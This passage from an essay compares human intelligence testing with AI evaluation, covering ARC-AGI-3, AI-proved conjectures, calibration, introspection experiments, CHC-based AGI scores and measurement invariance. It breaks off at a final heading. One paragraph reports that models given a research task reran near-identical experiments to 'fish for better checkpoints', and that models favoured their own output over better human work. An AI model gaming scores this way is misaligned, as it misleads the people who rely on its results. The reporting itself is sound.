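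| | Solved, one nexiom enough | Solved, both needed | Average tests when solved, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 solved the harder version more often than adults did, using about as many tests. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models remain below the top human explorers, but they chose those people for their perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

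Their results also support Gopnik's emphasis on exploring for oneself. When both nexioms were needed, 69 per cent of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who only watched someone else's tests. The figure was 12 per cent among people who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's.

No children took part, and the text game had only four objects. Gopnik has said that she would revise her view for a system that could "explore the actual external world" by itself and revise its beliefs as a result. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a richer setting, a game similar to Minecraft. Children and adults played for up to 20 minutes without any stated aim, while the artificial agents learned from scratch over a million steps. Adults explored better than agents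 rewarded for variety or novelty. But an agent rewarded for the game's own achievements matched adults on one of five measures, so the choice of rewards explains part of the agents' weakness. These agents were not language models, and unlike the adults they had no prior knowledge of objects such as pickaxes.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Two pianists may play a piece equally well even though one learned it in a week and the other in a year. The computer scientist François Chollet argues that AI tests usually measure only skill, which in this example is how well each pianist plays. Engineers can give a system skill at almost any task through enough practice or built-in knowledge, so Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, describes this efficiency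 as the ratio at which a player converts information from its surroundings into a working strategy.

Chollet (2026) introduced the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. The games avoid language and specialised knowledge. People could solve all of the games, though this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person could solve them all. The best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

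The scoring made the difference look larger. The Decoder gives the original formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A machine that took 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore scored 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent. The human figure came from the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that such a tight baseline could let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score.

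Six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second score is the fairer comparison with people, because they don't lose their train of thought between moves. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with that memory and at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent by December.

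Counting actions leaves out the computation behind each move and everything the model learned beforehand. A four-year-old has heard tens of millions of words at most, while engineers train language models on trillions. Evolution also prepared the child, and nobody knows how to count that, but by Chollet's definition the model's training still matters. Most models' internal numbers stay fixed while people use them, so what a model learns during a game lasts only as long as its notes or stored reasoning, whereas a nurse's years on a ward permanently change what she notices.

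On short puzzles with fixed rules, the best models now do as well as ordinary adults. ARC Prize says that such games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and models still fall short of people at lasting learning, such as the kind a nurse does on a ward. The evidence doesn't show a difference of type. Language models went from failing at blicket puzzles to matching adults in three years without becoming a different kind of system.

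### Insight and invention

Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, describes insight problems, which people solve by finding a new way to represent them. In one, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and you must work out how many to take out to be sure of a matching pair. The answer is three, because there are only two colours. The ratio is irrelevant, though many people start calculating with it. In another, two strings hang from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both, and the solution is to tie a screwdriver to one and set it swinging.

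Roitblat, a data scientist, thinks insight problems are hard for machines because it is often impossible to tell whether one is getting closer to a solution until the problem is nearly solved. Most machine learning works by measuring how close an attempt is to the goal and then improving it. He predicted that computers would lag behind people in creativity "for some time", which does not imply that they can never catch up.

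The sock puzzle can no longer test this, because models have probably read the answer. Open problems in mathematics are better tests, since nobody has written the answer down. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that for any exponent *c* above 1, even 1.001, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^*c* such pairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The proof shows that for some *c* above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^*c* such pairs.

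In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a proof-checking program can verify. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as any problem in NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a construction is very close to what Roitblat means by a new representation. It also counters the argument, suggested by Pothos and Widdows's discussion, that a system without a body can't invent.

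These successes came from a large number of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. But mathematicians also fail to solve most open problems, and a failure on one problem doesn't make the solution to another less inventive.

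Yet models did badly that same month when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to invent a way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The target was a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent ignoring how much it slowed training, and was apparently copied from older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

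Two other studies help to explain the contrast. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a computer tried out each of the models' ideas and returned a score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that such easily verified tasks reveal little about open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

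| Task | What counts as success | How somebody checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a conjecture | A valid proof or counterexample | Step by step, by experts or a program | Several famous problems solved |
| Improve on a standard training method | A higher score | Automatically, after each idea | 69.4 per cent, against 48.0 for the standard method |
| Match a new human training method | An equally large gain | Expensive experiments with random variation | 15 per cent of the gain from one model, none from the other |
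| Answer an open research question | A result that experts find sound and worthwhile | The original authors' judgement | Both results rejected |

The models did worse as success became harder to define or check. Luck can help someone find a proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Engineers can also train a model by trial and error wherever a program can check its answers. Epoch's task had a score too, but each experiment was expensive and the results varied by chance, so a useless method could seem to help. On an open research question, the agent must also decide which results matter.

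This comparison is imperfect, however. The mathematical results came from unreleased models, which may be stronger than the ones Epoch tested. A shortage of ideas also wasn't the whole problem, because newer models that had apparently memorised the human method still couldn't fully match its results.

The evidence shows no gap in type between humans and machines in inventing solutions that can be checked exactly, and the best machines have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Machines currently lag behind humans in research that requires choosing a good question and judging an uncertain answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found the same gap in more ordinary work. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

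### Knowing what one knows

Judging one's own work is part of metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and using that knowledge to decide what to do. Psychologists often test it by asking people how sure they are of their answers. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 80 per cent sure.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each get seven out of ten questions right. Ann says she is 70 per cent sure every time, and Ben says 95 per cent every time. Carol says 90 per cent for the seven she gets right and 20 per cent for the three she gets wrong. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of right answers at that level of confidence. The Brier score takes each answer separately:

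Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

| | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Carol | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A test of self-knowledge should measure both calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model could be well calibrated just by knowing its average success rate and reporting it as its confidence in every answer. It would then resemble Ann, a hypothetical test-taker who is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which of her answers are wrong. A second test-taker, Carol, is less well calibrated because she is slightly too cautious about her right answers and too hopeful about her wrong ones, yet she knows exactly which answers to check.

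Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared people's confidence with that of several chatbots. Both tended to be overconfident, but people adjusted their estimates better after doing a task. In a game of identifying sketches, Gemini got fewer than one of 20 sketches right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14. That model is now old, but the gap seems to remain, because recent models in Ackerman's game were still worse than people at recognising their own ignorance when the models had no time to reason.

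Introspection, or reporting one's own internal states, is harder to test because a fluent report may be a guess. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had evidently learned this explanation from people's writing, not by observing its own computation.

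To check whether a report depends on the state it describes, Lindsey put known states into models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. Record the network's activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtract its activity for ordinary text.
2. Add the difference to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask whether the model notices an injected thought, and what it is about.

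Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. These models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and often guessed a common word such as "apple". Models therefore seem to have some access to their internal states, but it is limited and unreliable.

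People don't always explain their own behavior reliably either. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old patient who laughed whenever surgeons stimulated a small area of her brain. She gave a different reason each time, such as a picture of a horse or how funny the doctors looked standing around. Lindsey found something similar in a model. When he made it say an out-of-place word, it normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the matching concept, it tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason.

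Nobody has given people and models the same test of introspection under comparable conditions, so it is unclear whether there is a gap, let alone a difference of type. Even a perfect score would not resolve Gardner's doubts about machines' self-understanding. He means a self that has felt experiences, and an accurate report of an injected concept doesn't show that the model felt anything.

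## What human test batteries leave out

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored around the human average on several IQ tests but could do almost nothing else. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman later challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo rejected the idea in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). A person with an average IQ can almost always cross a room, follow a conversation and remember what happened yesterday, so examiners don't test for these abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote for the OECD that human tests serve to tell people apart and take the basic features of human intelligence for granted. If people have an ability that machines can't match, human tests may not measure it.

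### Abilities that nearly everyone has

An item that everybody passes is no use for ranking people. Suppose that a proportion *p* of test-takers pass an item and score 1, while the rest score 0. The item's variance, a measure of how much people's scores on it differ, is

variance = *p* × (1 − *p*)

An item's variance is highest when half the people pass it, and this variance limits how strongly the item can correlate with another. If 99 per cent of people pass an easy item and 50 per cent pass a harder one, the correlation is highest when everyone who fails the easy item also fails the harder one. Then 50 per cent of people pass both, compared with 49.5 per cent if the items were unrelated. Dividing the difference, 0.005, by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.0995 × 0.5, gives a correlation of only 0.10. The table repeats the calculation for other items, using a sample the size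 of the WAIS-5 norm group.

| Proportion who pass | Variance | People who fail, out of 2,020 | Highest possible correlation with an item that half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 202 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A test item that everyone passes correlates with nothing, so walking barely registers as a factor among healthy adults. The same is true of following a conversation, even though it is a complicated task. Publishers also have reason to drop such items, because they take up testing time and add the same point to everyone's score.

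Experimental psychologists have met the same problem with tasks that show a clear effect across a group but rank individuals inconsistently. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of printed colour words. As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, blue ink is harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". Even small samples show this effect, but the people who slow down most on a first test are often not the ones who slow down most on a second. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) measured how consistently seven classic tasks of this kind ranked people. The results ranged from 0 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect consistency.

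The explanation is that reliability depends on how much people really differ:

reliability = true variance between people ÷ (true variance + variance from measurement error)

Suppose that the wrong word slows people by 100 milliseconds on average, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If people's true delays have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, reliability is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.8. If the standard deviation of true delays is only 10 milliseconds, reliability falls to 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2, even though the average delay is still 100 milliseconds. So the less people differ in a mental process, the harder it is to study that process by comparing them. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* describes this as a division between research that looks for processes everyone has and research that needs people to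 differ. Intelligence batteries come from the research tradition that needs people to differ.

Researchers can sometimes recover the differences by changing the task. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that versions of these tasks that pushed people to process the conflicting information ranked people reliably in under 100 trials per task. Similarly, adults who can all cross a ward would differ if the floor were wet and they had to carry a full cup in each hand. But that would measure who is best at a hard version, and somebody looking for what machines lack may care more about the easy version, which nearly everyone can do.

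Whether an item has any variance depends on who takes it. Psychologists and doctors do test easy abilities in people who may not have them. About half of children can walk alone by their first birthday, so for one-year-olds *p* is close to 0.5 and walking is an excellent item. Developmental scales include it, along with sitting up and following simple instructions. After a stroke, an examiner may check whether a patient can stand from a chair, name a pencil or understand a short story.

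The same easy items can reveal weaknesses in machines that are able to pass difficult professional examinations. In 2024 Roy Dayan and colleagues gave several chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a ten-minute screening test for dementia on which a healthy adult normally scores at least 26 out of 30. The chatbots scored between 16 and 26, and all of them did badly on tasks such as drawing a clock face. Those models are now old, and a low score doesn't mean that a chatbot has anything like dementia.

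The variance argument is therefore right about standard adult batteries and about any list of abilities that psychologists derive from them by factor analysis. Such a list could omit a competence that every healthy person has. Adding easy items would fix this, so the argument doesn't show that the competence is untestable. It also gives no reason to think that machines lack it.

### Abilities that batteries skip

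People differ a great deal in how well they can thread a needle or identify a spice by smell, so the variance argument can't explain why batteries leave these abilities out. CHC theory includes them. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reproduce a list of 16 broad abilities that McGrew published in 2009. Five of them are physical or sensory abilities that the best-known batteries hardly touch:

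- tactile abilities, such as recognising an object by feel
- kinesthetic abilities, such as sensing where one's limbs are
- olfactory abilities, such as telling smells apart
- psychomotor abilities, such as moving with precision and coordination
- psychomotor speed, or how fast one can make simple movements

The reasons are mostly practical. Testing touch or smell takes special equipment, and the first successful intelligence tests, in France in 1905, were designed to find children who would struggle at school, where touch and smell matter little. Some surveys of the theory for computer scientists have shortened the list further. *AI Evaluation* (2014) lists ten broad abilities, none of them among these five, and remarks that the ten seem to correspond to subfields of AI. That is fair for vision or hearing, but the missing abilities also have a subfield, robotics.

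### A CHC-based score for AI

The most ambitious attempt to apply CHC theory to machines has the same omission. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The 33 authors include McGrew. They divide cognition into ten domains, give each a weight of 10 per cent, and describe tasks for each, many of them adapted from human batteries. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. These are the scores they gave to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

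| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

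Almost any adult would pass many of the tasks, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or recalling the main conflict in a film from last weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, though it had full marks in mathematics. So a battery based on human abilities can reveal a large gap between people and a machine, as long as it includes things people find easy. This result fits the earlier evidence that models are weak at lasting learning, and it counters the view that human tests can only make machines look good.

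Emotional and social competence get much less attention. Judging what somebody else believes is worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5 got both. Hendrycks and colleagues say the framework also covers understanding other people's feelings under common sense, and recognising emotions in faces under describing images. But common sense is worth only 2 points and visual perception 4, and most of those tasks have nothing to do with emotions. A machine that couldn't respond well to a frightened patient could therefore lose very few points.

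They leave out motor skills and touch entirely because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That justifies ignoring the strength of a robot's arm, but not how well the machine controls it, which *AI Evaluation* treats as a proper subject for AI. The toy duck experiment showed that poor control can cause a machine to fail even when its arm is good enough.

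Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply their reason consistently either. Their tasks include transcribing speech, speaking in a natural voice, keeping a musical beat, reacting quickly to a signal, and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. All of these involve sensing or producing something physical. One visual task is to choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but nothing in the framework requires a machine to close one. Touch may warrant less weight than sight and hearing if it supplies less of the information people think about, but it shouldn't be given zero weight.

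Their better defence is in the study's limitations, where they say the framework is not exhaustive and deliberately excludes abilities such as Gardner's kinesthetic intelligence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes its own CHC-based measure the same way, since a system could score 95 per cent on it and still lack motor control. Choosing a narrower subject is legitimate, as long as nobody takes a score of 100 per cent to mean a machine can do everything a person can.

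The total also depends heavily on the weights. If the five skipped abilities each counted as much as one of the ten domains, and GPT-5 scored nothing on them because it has no body, its 57 points would be out of 150, or 38 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a different measure based on CHC theory:

generality = 0.5 × average score on cognitive domains + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

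That split would halve GPT-5's score from 57 per cent to about 29. The paper justifies this weighting by the body's central role in human cognition, but children who have never been able to crawl or handle things can still reason normally, so half seems too much. No research could establish the right figure, because the weights depend on what someone wants the total to summarise.

Adding up the points can also let a strong domain hide a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore calculates the overall score in several ways that let strengths make up for weaknesses to different degrees. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-5 would score zero because of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total could mislead by hiding weak domains, and they recommend publishing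 the whole profile. The profile is also more useful for comparing people with machines, since it at least shows where to look for a difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have published no newer scores. In August 2026 their website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in September Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the GPT-5 figures. These figures are now out of date. The three points GPT-5 lost for reasoning about new problems were all for working out hidden rules, and GPT-6 Astra has since finished nearly all of ARC Prize's games, which depend on that skill. GPT-6 Astra's total would almost certainly be higher than GPT-5's 57, but nobody can say how much higher without running the tasks.

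People have nonetheless announced that AGI is here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said so when Astra came out, without naming a definition or a test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues answer these questions openly, so a critic can see that their definition need not be treated as final.

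### Written examinations

Pothos and Widdows trace the neglect of physical skill to the much older practice of choosing officials by written examination. China did this for centuries, and in 1854 the Northcote–Trevelyan report recommended it for Britain, partly as a way of "establishing a proper distinction between mechanical and intellectual labour". In their example of a broken boiler, such a system counts the person who can describe the fault and order the parts as more intelligent than the person who makes the repair. They argue that AI researchers inherited this attitude. Turing, for example, praised his own typed test for separating people's physical abilities from their intellectual ones.

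They conclude that intelligence tests have relied too much on language, and that chatbots have exposed this weakness. A system that learns from an enormous amount of writing should do especially well on written tests. GPT-5's scores fit this pattern. It earned a combined 29 out of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

The argument describes the history of school and civil-service examinations better than that of intelligence batteries. In the main individually administered batteries, an examiner asks the test-taker questions aloud and hands over objects such as coloured blocks to arrange. Pothos and Widdows themselves mention the US Army's non-verbal test for recruits in the First World War, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Psychologists have been trying to reduce the role of language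 in these tests for over a hundred years. But most of their non-verbal tasks still use small, tidy symbols on a page or a table, which is very different from practical work such as mending a boiler.

A total score that gives a lot of weight to written tasks will make a language model look more like a person than it is, and won't show how the model would do on the other tasks. Pothos and Widdows claim more than their argument supports when they write that unique human competences "invariably correspond to the animal stuff", by which they mean tasks that suit the human body or benefit from human empathy. The history of examinations explains why people neglected such tasks, but we have to test machines on them to find out whether people will stay ahead. Trade colleges already examine heating engineers by giving them a faulty boiler and some tools. Examiners could give a robot the same test and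 mark its diagnosis separately from how well it handles the tools.

### Sternberg on practical ability and wisdom

Sternberg thinks intelligence tests have barely moved beyond the school-like tasks that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon chose in 1905 because they were easy to set and vary. In his view, this is because psychologists judge a new test by whether its results agree with those of the old ones, so a test of something different looks like a failure. He thinks even the supposedly culture-free puzzles with geometric shapes depend on culture, since children in Western schools grow up with such shapes and children who learn to hunt or fish may not. His evidence is that the large rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century was greatest on these puzzles, though scores on a culture-free test should have changed least.

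Sternberg's alternative is *adaptive intelligence*, the ability to cope with one's surroundings by learning from them, changing them or finding better ones. It includes practical ability and goes together with wisdom, which he describes as seeking a common good by balancing people's interests over the short and long term. The nurse uses practical ability to find a substitute for a broken drip stand, and wisdom to decide whether to tell an anxious patient about a delay that may not happen. Sternberg suggests measuring a person in many situations and reporting the whole spread of results, because someone may be wise at work but foolish at home.

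Robert Sternberg has tried to build better tests, with mixed results. In a study he and colleagues published in 2001, 85 children in rural Kenya answered questions about local herbal medicines. Those who knew more did no better on school-type tests, and did worse on some, perhaps because families who expected a child to stay in school spent less time teaching the child about herbs. This shows that useful knowledge can develop separately from success at school. It is weaker evidence for a separate ability, since CHC theory already includes specialised knowledge.

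Critics challenged Sternberg's broader claims. In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's test of analytical, creative and practical ability and found that the three scores correlated with one another and with conventional intelligence tests, as one would expect if all three largely measured *g*. That year Linda Gottfredson argued that the case for a practical intelligence as important as *g* rested on a few small studies and a selective reading of the evidence. Sternberg replied to both. In 2006 he and his colleagues reported that adding creative and practical tests to the SAT, an American university entrance test, roughly doubled the share of variation in students' first-year marks that they could predict.

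That last study is the right kind of answer to Sternberg's own complaint, because a new test doesn't have to agree with the old ones if it predicts something important that they miss. But the study combined creative tests with practical ones, so we can't tell from the overall result how much practical ability contributed, and university marks are an odd measure of how well somebody copes outside school. Sternberg has shown that IQ tests miss things that matter to people's lives, but he hasn't established that these things are a single practical ability or that his tests measure it.

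His tests would also be poor at separating people from machines. Many of the practical items describe a situation in writing and offer a choice of responses, much like the emotional-intelligence tests on which language models beat the average person. A model could do very well on them without ever having to act in such a situation. Wisdom is even harder to score, since people who balance the same interests carefully may reach different decisions.

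Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, call analytical, creative and ethical reasoning "uniquely human". This is no longer believable for analytical reasoning, because AI has settled mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and those proofs also took a good deal of creativity. The claim about ethical reasoning may hold up longer, but gaps in IQ tests can't support it, because a test that doesn't measure wisdom provides no evidence about whether a machine has any.

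The same caution applies to everything that batteries omit. They also leave out smell, but that isn't evidence that machines can't detect a gas leak, and people can find out by testing gas detectors. Engineers likewise discovered robots' difficulties with housework by putting them in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms and counting the failures. A perfect score on a battery with no housework in it would not have justified expecting the robots to succeed.

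## Whether the same score means the same thing in a person and a machine

A battery can also test the right ability but measure it wrongly in machines. Suppose a hospital writes a test on spotting when patients are in pain, and a nurse and a language model get the same score. The nurse's score probably reflects what she would notice on the ward. The model's score might also reflect what it would notice there, or it might reflect how many similar questions were in its training data.

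### Measurement invariance

Psychologists often treat a test score as the sum of three parts:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the average score of test-takers whose ability is zero, and the loading is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. Error is luck, such as a good guess, and averages out to nothing. Leaving error aside, three test-takers could all reach 25 in different ways:

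| | Intercept | Loading | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Model B | 25 | 0 | anything | 25 |

The nurse has four times model A's ability. Model B would score 25 whatever its ability, so its score gives no information about it.

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of either group with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score. The intercept and the loading must then be the same in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) describes how invariance could fail among people. If a teacher gave sixth-graders an undergraduate mathematics exam, the differences between their scores might mostly reflect who managed to look up answers on a phone.

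Researchers test for invariance in steps:

1. They give the same items to many members of each group.
2. In each group separately, they check whether the items sort into the expected abilities.
3. They require the loadings to be equal in both groups, and check whether this makes the model fit the scores much worse.
4. They do the same with the intercepts.

If the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, as with the nurse and model A, researchers can compare members of the same group but not the two groups' averages.

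Even if a test passes every step, the same score can mean different things in people and machines, because the method works by finding items that behave oddly compared with the rest. If something other than ability made every item easier for machines by the amount that extra ability would, the results would look the same as if the machines had extra ability. Checking for this would require evidence from outside the test, such as how the machine did on the ward.

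### What counts as a population of machines

Testing for invariance takes many machines, because a loading describes how scores change as ability changes, and nobody can see that in a single test-taker. For people, researchers can use a large sample like the publisher's norm group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think machines have no equivalent, since a machine can behave in any way that somebody can program. Someone could write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so even the order of difficulty might not carry over. Researchers have tried three substitutes:

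| Population | Source of the differences | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs of one model | Random choices among likely next words | Answers may hardly vary |
| One model playing many characters | Instructions such as "I love to hike" | Scores may reflect how the model plays the parts |
| Many different models | Size, design and training | Many models share data or an ancestor |

The first substitute often fails because the answers vary too little. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most questionnaire items on every run, even when the researchers increased the randomness.

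Comparing different models avoids that problem, but many models aren't independent of each other. In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but that developers had made many of them from a few originals. Testing all 4,500 would therefore give far fewer than 4,500 independent cases. Even models developed separately learn from much the same web pages, so they may share mistakes that unrelated people wouldn't.

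Researchers can still test for invariance. Psychologists can study relatives if they account for how they are related, and researchers can choose a specific group, such as all the chatbots on sale in a given month. But the result would hold only for that group, which would soon be out of date.

### What questionnaires have shown

Most of the evidence on invariance comes from personality questionnaires. These usually measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and in large samples their answers sort into five groups that match the traits.

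When Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each play 100 characters, the models' answers didn't sort into the five personality traits. The models failed the second step of the invariance test, so the researchers couldn't formally compare loadings. Human answers don't fit the simplest version of the five-trait theory well either, but they come close once the analysis allows for people who tend to agree with everything. The same allowance gave no usable result for any of the models.

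The difference can be large even on a single item. Among people, describing oneself as inventive has a loading of 0.60 on openness. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues put the loading at 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variance in answers that openness accounts for, which is 36 per cent among people and about 6 per cent among the runs of GPT-4.

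Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested far more models, 244 from 49 families. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and only 3 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between models. They conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. This is reasonable for the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that models have no stable character. If developers had trained every model to be equally friendly, friendliness would barely register as a factor, just as the ability to walk would barely register in a study of healthy adults.

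### Agreeing with everything

Models' answers may reflect a habit of answering instead of a trait. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are opposites, so a worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both is showing response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement. On a scale from 1 to 5, two formulas separate the trait from the bias:

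neuroticism = 3 + (first answer − second answer) ÷ 2

bias = (first answer + second answer) ÷ 2 − 3

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Someone who always agrees | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Among the people, average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82, as expected if the trait drives the answers. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models across all five traits, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item.

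Those percentages are shares of the differences *between* models, so even a small bias would make them high if the models had nearly the same traits. But the models' bias was also larger in absolute terms. On one measure, it was 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for models that anyone can download, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the bias was not simply eagerness to please.

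Response bias can make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists usually consider it a good sign when a questionnaire's items correlate with one another. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but hardly at all when about half were scored in each direction. Tasks in which models chose between gambles were no better. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that simply prefers option B will appear to prefer risk.

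### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

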